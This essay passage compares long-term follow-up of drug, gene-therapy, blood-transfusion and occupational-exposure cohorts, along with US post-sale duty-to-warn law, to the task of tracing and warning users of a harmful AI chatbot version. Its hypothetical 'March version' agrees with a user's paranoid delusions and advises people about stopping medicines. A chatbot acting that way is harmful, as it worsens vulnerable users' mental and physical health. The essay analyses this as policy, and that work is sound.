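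Evidence became harder to get as people died or moved. NIDDK's *2007 Meeting Minutes* describe a recipient who died in 2003 and whose death certificate read "CJD-End Stage". Four years later the committee still could not confirm the case, because Westat had not been able to reach the next of kin and get the medical records. In 2010 the committee discussed another man whose relatives it could not find. Westat had to destroy its copies of death certificates after one year, so someone would have to request his again.

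Contact with living recipients also declined. The government wrote to them every year until 2003, when it told them it would put future updates on a website and mail them only on request. Recipients were still contacting NIDDK in 2007 and 2010 to ask why the letters had stopped. A website reaches only people who remember to check it, which is hard to expect of someone whose treatment ended in childhood.

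The follow-up contract cost $252,785 in fiscal year 2024, according to NIH's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Surveillance in Recipients of Human Growth Hormone* (2024). That is about $40 a year for each of the 6,272 people originally named, not counting government scientists' time. At the same rate, following the two million accounts that used the March version would cost about $80 million a year. The actual cost could be much lower, because checking two million names against a database costs far less per person than checking six thousand. But a company would need its users' legal names to run that check.

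In March 2026 the committee still counted 36 cases, and it expected the project to end between June and September, after 41 years. Whether it closed on schedule is unconfirmed, and in late July NIDDK's fact sheet still described monitoring as continuing. If the project did close, everyone who began treatment after 1975 was followed for less than 51 years, the longest known interval. This matters most for the people who started treatment just before the new purification step was introduced.

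### Planning follow-up before the harm appears

Before anyone receives a gene therapy, regulators decide how long to follow the recipients. Early trials in France and Britain gave them reason to be careful. Doctors used a virus to carry a working gene into the cells of children with a severe inherited immune deficiency. Several years later, some of the children developed a cancer resembling leukaemia because the virus had inserted its DNA in a harmful place.

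FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020) recommends basing the length of follow-up on what the product does in the body. A developer works through a short series of questions:

1. Does the product edit the genome? If so, everyone who receives it in a trial should have long-term follow-up.
2. If not, does it stay in the body? If it disappears, long-term follow-up may be unnecessary. Developers skip this question if they use the product only to alter cells outside the body.
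3. Does it insert itself into a person's DNA or otherwise alter it? If so, follow-up is needed.
4. If not, can it lie dormant and become active again, as herpesviruses can? If so, follow-up is also needed.

The answers lead to the following periods, which a developer can ask to change as evidence accumulates.

| Type of product | Recommended follow-up |
|---|---|
| Viruses and other carriers that insert genes into DNA | 15 years |
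| Genome-editing products | Up to 15 years |
| Herpesviruses that can lie dormant, and microbes that cause persistent infection | Up to 15 years |
| Adeno-associated viruses, which can keep a gene active for years without inserting it | Up to 5 years |

For the first five years, a health professional should examine each person at least annually and record any new cancer, infection, or neurological, autoimmune or blood disorder. Investigators should also record other drugs and cancer-causing exposures, because these could explain a later illness. They should test for traces of the product at least once a year until none remain. After five years, an annual telephone call or questionnaire can be enough. The consent form must explain all of this before treatment, so that people know to expect contact years later.

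No laboratory test can show whether a chatbot's influence persists in a person. A regulator could still follow the FDA in basing the length of follow-up on the product's properties, for example by asking for longer follow-up if a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, presents itself as a companion or is popular with children. These criteria would be rough guesses about risk, whereas the FDA's questions are based on known biological mechanisms.

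The 2020 guidance recommends continuing follow-up after approval, because trials of gene therapies are small and a product may reach the market before its first recipients have completed 15 years of follow-up. FDA's *Postapproval Methods to Capture Safety and Efficacy Data* (2025) suggests cheaper ways to collect the data, including health records, insurance claims, existing registries and remote appointments. It warns that records become fragmented when patients change insurer, and that a registry may attract people who are sicker or healthier than the average patient. Children need special arrangements because they will have to give their own consent as adults.

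In 2020 the FDA advised a company that was about to close to consult it about completing the follow-up. The newer guidance, from 2025, recommends a plan for this, including the money to carry it out. Requiring such a plan would be sensible for AI start-ups, but even for gene therapy it is only recommended. The guidance was still a draft when Calcott reviewed it in *In Case You Missed Them* in September 2026. In *Strengthening Postapproval Monitoring* (2025), the law firm Hyman, Phelps & McNamara describes 15 years of follow-up as difficult in practice and hopes that regulators can relax it if delayed harms prove rare.

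Patients are also hard to keep in follow-up. Nicole Verdun, a former FDA regulator, said at a conference panel that people lose interest in follow-up once they feel well (Kariyawasam-Chavez, 2026, *Who Should Track Gene Therapy Outcomes Long Term?*). Families may reasonably wonder why a child needs annual checks after a treatment that doctors described as a potential cure. A chatbot user who never felt ill would have even less reason to respond to follow-up.

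### Three other designs

For some drugs, patients have had to join a registry to get the medicine. Clozapine, used for schizophrenia that other medicines have not helped, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells. In the United States, prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a national programme, and pharmacies could not routinely dispense the drug unless the patient was having regular blood tests. Very few patients are lost to follow-up in this kind of registry, because anyone who drops out stops receiving the drug.

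This requirement could also interrupt treatment for someone seriously ill if a form was missing, which was the programme's main fault. The FDA ended the programme in 2025 after concluding that it was no longer needed to ensure that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, and that removing it would improve access. Doctors should still order the blood tests. An AI company could easily require verified contact details before anyone uses its chatbot, and its records would be nearly complete. But this would exclude people who need anonymity, including some who turn to a chatbot because they are afraid to tell anyone else.

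Women who have taken a particular drug can volunteer for a *pregnancy exposure registry*. They enrol during pregnancy, ideally before any test has shown whether the baby is healthy, and researchers later record the outcome. If women enrolled afterwards, those whose babies had birth defects would be more likely to come forward, making the drug look more dangerous than it is. The North American AED Pregnancy Registry, which studies epilepsy drugs, found major malformations in about 9% of babies exposed to valproate early in pregnancy, compared with about 1% in its unexposed comparison group.

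Researchers could apply the same principle to a new AI companion by enrolling users in their first week. Follow-up would be harder than for pregnancy, which ends within nine months with an outcome that doctors record anyway. Dependence on a chatbot has no fixed endpoint, so researchers would have to choose when to check for it and would lose contact with some users between checks.

In the FDA's Sentinel system, health insurers and other organisations keep their own patient data in a common format instead of adding it to a central list. The FDA's coordinating centre sends each of them the same program, which might count how many people on a certain drug went to hospital with bleeding. Each organisation runs the program on its own data and generally returns only totals or other results that don't identify anyone.

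Sentinel's pilot system showed that this method can quickly correct a false alarm but still miss some harms. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. A query in the pilot found that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin, the older alternative. The reports probably reflected the attention that a new drug attracts. A later FDA study of older patients, which adjusted more fully for differences between the two groups, found that dabigatran caused more bleeding in the stomach and gut than warfarin, but less in the brain.

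Sentinel depends on insurers that know both which drug a person received and what happened to them afterwards. With chatbots, the AI company has the records of use, and hospitals or insurers have the health records. These can be combined only if the two sides can match their records for the same person. Sentinel's totals also do not identify patients, so if one revealed a danger, someone would still have to use the insurers' or doctors' records to find the people to contact.

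### How far the comparison with drugs holds

All of these designs rely on a drug having a fixed composition, a measurable dose, a prescriber and an entry in a medical record. AI services differ on each point, but not every difference makes follow-up harder.

| | Drug | AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Usually the same in every pack | Changes between versions and with each conversation |
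| Dose | Known from the prescription, though the patient may not take it | Time and frequency of use can be logged exactly, but their meaning is unclear |
| Prescriber | Usually knows the patient and the reason for treatment | Usually nobody |
| Medical record | Links the drug to later illness | Rarely mentions AI use |

Follow-up does not require a product with a fixed composition, since the growth hormone varied from batch to batch and its recipients were still followed. An AI company that logs which version each account used would also have, from the first day, the kind of record that the US government lacked for the hormone, because 41 years of investigation could not establish which patients received which batches.

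One AI version can give a different answer to every user. Suppose 300 in a million people would suffer some illness anyway, and one version triples the risk for the 2% of users who ask it about their medicines. The rate among all its users rises only from 300 to 312 per million. Researchers who knew only who had used the version would probably miss this 4% increase. To find the danger, they would also need to know what kind of help people had asked for, which is much more sensitive information than a version number.

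Pharmacy records are an imperfect measure of dose because patients do not always take the medicine they collect. AI records are clearly better here, since a server can record the time and length of every session. It is harder to decide what to count. For growth hormone, the length of treatment mattered. The people who had developed CJD by 1991 had received the hormone for a median of 100 months, compared with 41 months for everyone who started before 1970. With ChatGPT, the trial by Zhao and colleagues gave some evidence that the age of the account may matter more than daily minutes. The subject of the conversations may matter too, because ten minutes of advice about a medicine could do more damage than a hundred hours of help with spreadsheets.

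In 1985 the government did not have the children's names and had to rely on the doctors who had prescribed the drug. This arrangement had protected the children's privacy for 22 years and still let officials find most of them when they needed to. It failed for 18% of them, presumably because some files had disappeared or some doctors could no longer help. AI has few equivalents to a prescriber. A school, clinic or employer that provides a chatbot may know who used it, but an ordinary ChatGPT user has no professional who chose the product for them, noted why they needed it and could later explain a warning.

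The lack of medical records is the most serious gap, because even perfect logs of use do not record who later fell ill. Asking users directly would miss many of them, as the Character.AI survey did after a year. The growth hormone project could last for decades largely because its main check, matching names against death records, did not require anyone to reply.

An AI company could do something similar for a smaller group by inviting a random sample of new users to give their legal names and dates of birth and to let researchers check their health records for a set number of years. Those who agreed would not be typical, and a sample of practical size would miss very rare harms. Researchers could still compare outcomes between versions, and other users would not have to reveal who they are.

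## What happens when people are contacted years later

In 1998 the US government asked blood banks and hospitals to find people who might have caught hepatitis C from transfusions as far back as 1988. Blood services use the term *lookback* for tracing past recipients of a product and telling them it may have been dangerous. Conditions were unusually good for a late warning. Hepatitis C often causes no symptoms for about 20 years, so a letter could reach people before they felt ill. A blood test could show whether they had the virus, and doctors had begun to treat it with some success.

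### Fifteen people in a thousand

Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published interim results in 2000. Of the recipients whose tracing was complete, 69% had died. Hospitals had notified 78% of the living, and about half of those notified took a test. Of those tested, 18.9% were positive, but 32% of the people who tested positive already knew they had the virus. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 completed tracings.

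| Stage | Share of previous stage | People remaining |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tracing completed | – | 1,000 |
| Still alive | 31% | 310 |
| Notified | 78% | 242 |
| Tested | about 50% | 121 |
| Positive | 18.9% | 23 |
| Did not already know | 68% | about 15 |

According to FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Blood and Blood Components* (2007), 5% to 20% of infected people might develop cirrhosis of the liver over 20 to 30 years. That would be one to three cases among 15 people, and treatment would prevent only some of them.

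Most of the loss came from deaths, as expected among people ill enough to need blood. Chatbot users are healthier, so fewer would be lost this way. If all 1,000 recipients had been alive and the other percentages had stayed the same, the lookback would have found about 50 people. An AI company would lose more users at the tracing stage, because it often has no name or postal address for them. The other large loss, from people not acting on the warning, might well recur with AI, since half of those told they might have a serious infection did not take a simple test for it.

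### From blood bank to hospital to patient

A donor can give blood early in an infection, before a screening test can detect it. If the donor tests positive at a later visit, the earlier donations may have been infected too. The blood bank knows which hospitals received them but not which patients did. Under the 2007 rule, the blood bank has to tell the hospital, and the hospital has to tell the patient or the patient's doctor. A companion rule from the agency that runs Medicare, CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2007), makes hospitals responsible for that second notification. The rules require blood banks and hospitals to keep their records for ten years. Hospitals must also have a funded plan for transferring those records if they close.

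A blood bank doesn't need a list of patients, because it and the hospital both record the number of each unit of blood. An AI developer and a deployer could divide the work the same way. The developer would tell the deployer which model version was at fault, and the deployer would look up the accounts that had used it. This would require the developer to give every version a fixed label, and the deployer to store that label with each account's dates of use.

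Keeping blood records for ten years can be long enough even for a disease that can stay silent for 20, because the records only have to last until the donor's infection is discovered. A lookback starts when the donor tests positive, which may happen long before any recipient feels ill. AI has no equivalent of the donor who returns and is tested. The first sign that a version was harmful may be illness among its users, so under a ten-year rule copied from blood, records could be discarded too early to trace a slow harm.

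### Writing to everyone or to a few

A hospital can trace the recipients of suspect donations or write to everyone who received blood in a certain period. A Canadian programme did both, and *An evaluation of the process and costs associated with targeted lookbacks* (2000) compares the two methods.

For the general notification, staff identified 21,016 people who had received blood between 1978 and May 1990 and were probably still alive. They sent registered letters and presumed that 64% had received them. The general notification and a later scheme for newer patients together cost 13 Canadian dollars per person believed contacted. Converting old paper records into electronic form took more than half of the money. The targeted search covered 256 recipients of suspect blood, of whom 84 were still alive and 47 had hepatitis C. It cost $4,174 per infected person notified.

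The two prices measure different things, but they can be compared. At $13 a letter, the general letter would cost the same per case as the targeted search if about one in 320 people contacted discovered an infection, ignoring the cost of the tests. If infections were more common than that, the general letter would be cheaper per case, but it would also worry up to 320 people for each person it helped.

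The targeted search depended on old records. If staff had looked only at transfusions after 1987, as the FDA recommended at the time, they would have missed 21 of the 47 infected people.

Tracing can be expensive even when a hospital has a patient's file. Los Angeles County paid a contractor to find 243 recipients its hospitals had not dealt with. *Retrospective targeted HCV lookback using centralized contracted notification service* (2003) reports that half had died and the contractor reached 21%. The work cost US$322 per case, or about $1,500 for each person reached. The contractor did find 35 of 66 people the hospitals had tried and failed to contact.

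The difference in cost would be even larger for an AI company. Emailing two million accounts costs almost nothing, while identifying the people who asked the March version about their medicines would require searching conversation logs. The general notice would also be more private, but most of its recipients would have no reason to worry.

### The dye workers of Augusta

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency, faced a harder search. Until 1972, the Augusta Chemical Company in Georgia had made beta-naphthylamine, a dye chemical that causes bladder cancer. Most of the workers were low-paid, non-union Black men, and nobody had warned them. NIOSH later found that the workers had four times the usual risk of the disease.

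The best available list was an incomplete microfilm of personnel records from 1972. According to *High-Risk Worker Notification* (Needleman, 1990), the workers had scattered across 30 states. Investigators sent second and third letters, telephoned, and asked friends and relatives. A local committee also published the names of 121 missing workers in a newspaper, without NIOSH's permission and possibly in breach of privacy law. Forty more people turned up as a result, and none objected.

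Ringen, in *The Case for Worker Notification*, gives the outcome for all 1,385 workers. Investigators presumed 272 were dead and had no address for another 19. They sent letters to the remaining 1,094, and the post office returned 245, so 849 people probably received one.

The letters explained in plain language that research strongly linked the chemical to bladder cancer, and they invited the workers to medical screening. NIOSH also advised them to stop smoking and have a urine test every year, and wrote to 900 local doctors. Needleman and Connally (2003), in *Long-Term Impact of Worker Notification*, report that 655 workers came for screening, while Ringen reports 749, so turnout was between 77% and 88% of the people who probably got a letter. Either turnout is far higher than the response to the hepatitis C notices. The screening was free, local organisers encouraged people to attend,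 and newspapers ran more than 50 articles about the programme.

Needleman's review lists 14 confirmed cases of bladder cancer in the whole group early in the follow-up. The first round of screening found only three of them. Four were identified from death certificates, and local urologists were already treating the other seven. More cases were likely, because most of the workers had not yet reached the average latency of about 21 years. The letters would therefore help only if the men kept going for tests.

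Many of the workers did not get tested regularly. In the mid-1990s Needleman and Connally arranged interviews with 70 of them. Nearly all (93%) knew that one negative test was not enough, yet 43% had not had a test in the previous five years. The most common explanation was that nobody had told them to go. "Tell me where to go and I'll be there," one man said. Cost was rarely the reason, since most had insurance. The workers most likely to have regular tests were those who received an annual invitation under a legal settlement with the company. A yearly reminder costs little, but someone has to keep the addresses current and go on paying for it, and NIOSH's funding had ended in 1984.

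The letters also left questions unanswered, and the men guessed at the answers. The letters had stressed early detection but had not described how well treatment worked, and 15 years later only 26% of the men knew that doctors could cure bladder cancer. About a third were unsure whether it could spread from person to person. Needleman's earlier review mentions workers who had stopped having sex with their wives because they thought the cancer was contagious.

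### When the letter is all there is

Most of NIOSH's later notifications were only letters, and people noticed them much less. Interviewers for Needleman's *Evaluation of NIOSH Notifications, Task II* (1996) telephoned a random sample of the 9,028 people who had been sent a letter because they had worked with Halowax, an insulating material. Of the 25 who were reached and agreed to talk, 11 did not remember the letter. The sample is tiny, and many of these people were elderly and had worked with the material more than 50 years earlier. Still, an agency that counted letters sent would have recorded all 11 as notified. *Methodologic Issues in Risk Communications to Workers* (Schulte, Boal and colleagues, 1993) reports that when NIOSH wrote to 1,663 people about a bladder cancer risk and gave them a free telephone number, 40 called.

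Personal contact helps reach more people. At another plant that had used beta-naphthylamine, the Drake Chemical Company in Pennsylvania, a coordinator followed up with people who had not answered two letters. *Drake Chemical Workers' Health Registry Study* reports that by the 40th month, the programme had notified 90% of the 366 living workers and enrolled 262 of them. Personal follow-up would be expensive for millions of chatbot users, but a company could afford it for a few hundred people at high risk.

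Consumer recalls show a similar difference between personal and public notice. At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission said that companies had repaired, replaced or refunded about 6% of recalled products in consumers' hands. When companies contacted buyers directly, the share was about 50%. Part of this gap is probably due to the type of product, because a company is more likely to have the address of someone who bought an expensive appliance than of someone who bought a toy.

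Security breaches are a closer comparison for AI, since companies usually announce them by email. In 2021, researchers led by the University of Michigan showed 413 people which known breaches had exposed their data. The participants had not known about 74% of these breaches, though some companies may never have written to them. In a 2020 study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Indiana universities, 63 people had accounts on sites that had announced a breach. Only a third changed their password there, and 13% did so within three months. People respond more readily when the company offers something easy to accept. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, 62% of those who remembered a recent breach notice said they had accepted free credit monitoring. People who remember a notice are also the most likely to have acted on it, so the rate among everyone notified is probably lower.

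A chatbot notice would have the weaknesses of a breach email, and it would often concern something the recipient stopped using years ago. To get a response like Augusta's, an AI company would have to offer something comparable to free screening, such as an appointment with a clinician who knew about the problem.

### Distress and lawsuits

Companies have often argued that letters notifying people of a health risk would do more harm than good. Schulte and colleagues describe a company expert who predicted that notifying 3,189 workers of a raised risk of melanoma would lead three of them to kill themselves, but they do not report whether any of the workers did.

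The available studies found much less distress than that. Psychologists tested 140 of the Augusta workers one month and seven months after screening and found no sign of serious psychological harm. *Effects of informing workers of their health risks* compared 133 workers who knew they had worked with toxic materials to 137 who had received no such warning. The informed workers reported more health problems, but the two groups did not differ significantly in mental health. In Augusta, 96% of the men interviewed years later were glad they had been told. That figure probably overstates approval of the programme, because Needleman and Connally interviewed only survivors who had gone for screening.

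Relatives described more strain than the workers did. Many men had tried to protect their wives by saying nothing. One wife knew her husband had gone for tests, but said, "I couldn't say I knew."

Some of the worst effects came from how other people reacted. At a B.F. Goodrich plant in Louisville, Kentucky, managers moved about 30 workers with abnormal liver tests to a separate workshop that made wooden pallets. The workers kept their hourly pay but lost overtime, and colleagues called the workshop "skid row". Later tests showed that vinyl chloride, the chemical in question, had not caused some of the abnormalities. Needleman's review attributes much of these workers' distress to the transfer and the stigma. In Augusta, one employer suspended a worker until he was screened, and a bank told another worker that his credit rating had fallen. A notice about a chatbot and mental illness could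 cause similar trouble if an employer saw it.

Companies also feared lawsuits, and Ringen counts 171 in Augusta, with claims totalling $300 million. The company settled 120 for an estimated total of $500,000, or about $4,200 each, and the courts dismissed the rest because the time limit had passed. Some workers had sued before NIOSH began its programme, so its letters cannot have caused all the claims. Ringen blames the earlier failure to warn. In two other notification projects, he knew of only two suits, both over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. He was campaigning for a law to make notification compulsory, and three projects are too few to settle the matter, but they don't support the prediction that letters alone lead to many lawsuits.

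### Telling people when nothing can be done

In 1990 the FDA recommended against a lookback to notify people about hepatitis C. CMS says this was because the tests could not distinguish a current infection from a past one, most of the notices would have been false alarms, little was known about how else the virus spread, and treatment had no known long-term benefit. In 1996 the FDA still did not recommend notifying patients. It changed its advice in 1998, after tests and treatments had improved.

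The opposing view is that people have a right to know about a risk whether or not a doctor can reduce it. In 1983 the CDC's ethics committee advised NIOSH to notify workers even if some were beyond medical help. Its principle was "to enhance individual knowledge even if the individual may potentially suffer from it". Ringen likewise argues that medical benefit is the wrong test, because people are entitled to make their own decisions about their lives. Someone with an untreatable illness may want to retire early, make a will, claim compensation or understand what happened.

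Another reason to distrust the claim that nothing can be done is that the people who make it may benefit from silence. In the 1950s and 1960s, under pressure from the Atomic Energy Commission, the US Public Health Service examined uranium miners regularly without telling them why. If told, these men could have looked for other work. By 1990 more than 400 miners had died of lung cancer. The claim can also become outdated, as it did for hepatitis C. Recipients in the growth hormone cohort could do nothing about CJD, but contacting them allowed officials to warn them of adrenal crisis, which was preventable.

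The argument for a *right not to know* rests on the same respect for people's decisions. If the choice is theirs, they must be able to choose not to know, and a letter permanently removes that option. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine protects a person's wish not to receive information about their own health. This wish is common. Most people with a parent affected by Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disease, decide against the test that would show whether they will develop it.

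Those people, however, already know they are at risk and are declining only the result. A former user who has never heard of a danger hasn't chosen ignorance, so a company that stays silent makes that choice for them. But the company can't simply ask whether they want to know, because asking would reveal that there is something to tell.

In 2004, British health authorities wrote to people with haemophilia and similar disorders whose treatment might have exposed them to variant CJD, which is untreatable. They told all of them about the general risk, partly so that hospitals could avoid passing the disease on through surgical instruments. Patients could then choose whether to find out if they had received a batch that included plasma from a donor who later developed the disease.

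Survey results can't settle how to treat people who don't fully share the majority's view. In the study of 270 workers, 90% thought that exposed workers should definitely be told. If the owners of the two million accounts were split the same way, 200,000 of them would be less sure.

A right to know also depends on there being a finding to report. *The epidemiologic basis for the notification of subjects of cohort studies* (1985) proposes criteria for deciding when a finding is solid enough to pass on, including the soundness of the study, statistical significance after adjustment, and the absolute lifetime risk. The adjustment is needed because researchers who check dozens of illnesses will find a few that look more common by chance. Absolute risk matters because a doubled risk may still be tiny.

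Suppose the evidence against the March version meets these criteria, and that version probably made delusions worse in some users. One of them is a woman who spent several weeks convinced that her neighbours were spying on her, and the chatbot agreed with her. She recovered and went back to work. Three years later, the company has to decide whether to tell her about this evidence.

She could discuss the information with her doctor, avoid long conversations with chatbots and perhaps seek compensation. It might also relieve some of her shame. But it could bring back a frightening period of her life, or persuade her that the chatbot was the only cause and that she can stop her medication. If she is ill again when the message arrives, reading a technology company's account of what its product did to her mind could feed a new delusion. Someone who shares her email account might also read the message.

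Unlike the people in the hepatitis C lookback, she also can't take a test to resolve the uncertainty. Four out of five people who took that test learned that they did not have the virus. She may never learn whether the chatbot caused her delusion, prolonged it or made no difference.

The company must also decide whom to contact. If it writes only to people whose conversations showed signs of delusion, they will learn that it has examined and classified their mental state. A message to everyone will mostly reach people who had no such trouble. By OpenAI's estimate, only about 1,400 of two million users would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

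On balance, she should be told. She can act on the information, and the company has too much to gain from deciding that she is better off not knowing. The objections are mainly about how to tell her. A short email to everyone who used the March version could say that there is new safety information about it, without implying anything about the recipient. A linked page could describe the evidence on delusions, advise people not to change their medication without seeing a doctor, and say where to get help. She could then choose not to open the page. But judging by how few people act on breach notices, many who would have wanted to know will not open it either.

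## When a maker must warn after release

There are good reasons to tell the woman whose delusions the March version may have worsened. It is a separate question whether the law can make the company write to her. In much of the United States it might, under a rule that judges developed for tyres, farm machinery and other things people buy. The argument for that rule has four premises:

1. The maker knows of a serious danger, and the users do not.
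2. The maker can find the users.
3. The users can still do something about the danger.
4. The harm that a warning would prevent outweighs the burden of giving it.

If all four hold, the maker should warn users. This conclusion also depends on the assumption that a company has more responsibility for a danger it created than a bystander who learns of it. For example, a university researcher who discovered the fault in the March version would not normally have to track down its users.

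### The four factors in American law

Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability turns this argument into a legal test. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, writes Restatements to summarise, and sometimes improve, the law that US judges make. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. Under this one, a company that sells or otherwise distributes a product is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn afterwards, if a reasonable seller would have warned. Whether a reasonable seller would have warned depends on four factors.

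| Premise | Factors in section 10 | In the two-million-account case |
|---|---|---|
| The maker knows and users do not | The seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk (factor 1) and can assume that users are unaware of it (part of factor 2) | Researchers have linked the March version to harm, and most users never knew there was a March version |
| The maker can find them | The seller can identify the people to warn (rest of factor 2) | Depends on the exposure records |
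| They can still act | A warning can reach them, and they can act on it (factor 3) | Some could restart a medicine, while others have recovered or died |
| The benefit outweighs the burden | The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning (factor 4) | Email is cheap, but it would also worry people whom the version never harmed |

The Iowa Supreme Court's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999) illustrates the test. In May 1993 Leo Lovick, an experienced farmer, stood under the folded wing of a borrowed cultivator and pulled out its safety pin. The linkage that should have held the wing had broken, and the wing fell on him. Wil-Rich had made about 35,000 of these cultivators since 1971. It first heard of such an injury in 1983, and eight more reports followed. In 1988 it began putting a warning about the danger on new machines, but it did not start contacting existing owners until 1994. The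 company explained that owners were hard to identify and find. The cultivator Lovick borrowed dated from 1981 and had had at least two owners.

Deere & Company, a competitor, began looking for the owners of a similar cultivator in 1983, and Wil-Rich learned of this in 1987. The jury awarded about $2.06 million, including $500,000 in punitive damages. The Iowa Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors only that a maker who learns of a dangerous defect must warn the people it is likely to affect. Jurors should also have considered how hard it was to find owners and warn them. The court therefore adopted section 10 but did not decide whether Wil-Rich had violated it, though it thought the evidence strong enough to let a jury consider punitive damages.

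A programme like Deere's would be useful evidence in an AI case too. Once one chatbot company has written to the users of a retired version, its competitors will find it harder to argue that they couldn't contact theirs.

### Courts that narrow the duty

*Proximity-Driven Liability* (Smith, 2013) cites a count of more than thirty states that have adopted some kind of duty after sale, but the duties differ. Illinois courts have generally refused to require warnings about a defect that the maker first discovered after the product left its control. In a 1993 Kansas case about another Wil-Rich cultivator, summarised in LexPlug's *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Manufacturing Co*, the state's highest court limited the duty to life-threatening hazards that the maker could not have foreseen at the time of sale. That duty might cover a chatbot that persuades people to stop taking heart medicine, but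 it would not cover one that makes them lonelier.

A federal court in Pennsylvania went further in 2023. *Federal District Court Recognizes Important Limitations on Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2023), a case note from the law firm Marshall Dennehey, reports that the judge confined the duty to "unusual products sold in small and distinct markets". The case involved a snow thrower allegedly bought from an anonymous seller at a flea market. A chatbot with two million accounts does not have a small market, so on a literal reading its maker would have no duty to warn. But the judge's reason was that makers of mass-market goods cannot trace the current owners, and a chatbot company with account records often can.

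The company may also have changed hands by the time anyone discovers the harm. Section 13 of the Restatement extends the duty to some businesses that take over a maker's customers. In litigation over a contraceptive device, plaintiffs asked a federal court to apply Section 13, but Florida law governed the claims, and Yeary (2025) notes that Florida has not adopted that section.

### Warning is not recall

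A recall requires the maker to take back or repair the product, and the Restatement treats it separately from a warning. Under section 11, a seller is liable for a failed recall only if it acted carelessly after a government order specifically required the recall or after it began one voluntarily. Courts in Iowa and Kansas have recognised a duty to warn but rejected a duty to refit old machines. Smith quotes an Illinois court that feared a general recall duty would make manufacturers guarantee that old products always met current standards. The main exceptions he describes come from aviation, where manufacturers keep advising their customers on maintenance.

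A cultivator manufacturer can mail owners a warning cheaply, but a recall is expensive. An AI company can withdraw a hosted version overnight but may struggle to find the people who used it. A car maker has to contact owners to repair their cars, whereas an AI company can fix its model without telling anyone, so a prompt fix is no evidence that users know about the danger.

Makers may also take less care when they can easily correct a product after release. In *Product Safety, Buybacks, and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, Spier (2011) used an economic model and found that makers have less incentive to design a safe product when they can buy back a dangerous one. An AI company that can replace a bad version within hours has a similar reason to release it early.

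### What the maker should know

In 2012 a ventilator caught fire in a house in Eden Prairie, Minnesota, 16 years after builders installed it. The homeowners' insurer sued McMillan, which made the motor. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc* (2018), the Minnesota Supreme Court found that McMillan knew of a substantial risk, which the company did not dispute. By then there had been about ten other fires, among roughly 66,000 ventilators in the United States and Canada, and investigators had not been sure of the cause.

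Ten reports of psychosis would prove much less about a chatbot, because some of its users would develop psychosis even without it. The company would usually need to compare groups before it could say it knew the chatbot was a cause.

A maker might still be liable for what it *should* have known. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), from the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, a man had fallen off the back of a golf car. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of the car. Textron's in-house lawyer asked for details but apparently told nobody else in the company. The judge allowed the claim to go ahead. Complaints left in a chatbot company's support inbox could count against it in the same way.

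The "should have known" standard does not clearly require a company to look for harm. The Restatement's commentary treats constant monitoring of products in use as usually too burdensome. Smith argued in 2013 that internet-connected products were making this view outdated, because their makers receive information about use whether or not they want it. His argument fits chatbots well, since their makers also receive information about use, but those companies don't automatically learn who fell ill.

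Textron also argued that the people involved already knew that riding on the back was dangerous. The judge replied that the test is what a reasonable seller would assume about users, regardless of what the injured man actually knew. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would be a weak defence for the March version under that test, because it would not alert anyone to a specific fault in advice about stopping medicines.

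### A maker with no customer list

McMillan won on the warning claim because it could not find the ventilators' owners. It had sold its motors to one company, Nutech, and had no records of where the finished ventilators went. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must prove all four factors, so McMillan had no duty to warn, even though it knew of the fires and the risk was serious.

Many AI developers are in McMillan's position, because only the app company that uses their model knows the customers. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these developers can still be liable as suppliers of a defective component, and that section 10 gives them continuing duties after release. But being liable for a faulty component doesn't mean a developer has to find everyone who used it. Usually, the most it could do is tell the app company. McMillan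 didn't need to tell Nutech, because Nutech already knew about the fires.

A chatbot company that deletes its account records after 30 days seems to have behaved worse than McMillan, because it had a customer list and destroyed it. The wording of section 10 still favours the chatbot company. Factor 1 covers what the seller "knows or reasonably should know", but factor 2 covers only people who "can be identified", not those the seller could have identified if it had kept sensible records.

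A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by knowing less about its customers. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), a law firm's guide, advises that a maker is more likely to have a duty to warn customers if it lets them register a product. The Minnesota justices rejected an older test partly because it counted a maker's voluntary warning as evidence of a duty, which might discourage warnings. Their own rule could backfire in a similar way by discouraging makers from keeping customer records.

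Courts could close the gap by asking whether a reasonable company would have kept the records. That would be fair to someone whose injury a short letter could have prevented, but it would also press companies to keep data on everyone, including people who chose a service because it deleted its records. A judge deciding one lawsuit years later is badly placed to weigh those interests for millions of users. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects to be sued, but when harm emerges late, the company may have deleted the records years before that. Because the duty to warn does not reliably imply a duty to keep records, legislators who want companies to be able to warn people need to explicitly require a basic exposure record.

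### A warning about a version that no longer exists

Lovick needed a warning to keep him out from under the wing. Nobody can use the March version any more, so a warning about it can help only people whose injury is still developing or treatable.

This matters in court because section 10 covers harm that results from the failure to warn. Suppose a man stopped his medicine on the chatbot's advice and had a stroke two weeks later, but the company had no reason to suspect a danger until three years later. A prompt warning could not have prevented the stroke, so section 10 would not help him, though he might have a claim that the product was defective when he used it. Section 10 would help him if he was still off the medicine when the company found out and he then had a second stroke.

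He would also have to persuade a jury that he would have acted on the warning. Wil-Rich argued that Lovick would have ignored a new warning because he had not read the warnings already on the machine. The Iowa Supreme Court left that question to a jury. An AI company could make a similar argument, since few people act on the emails they get about data breaches.

### When a service is "after sale"

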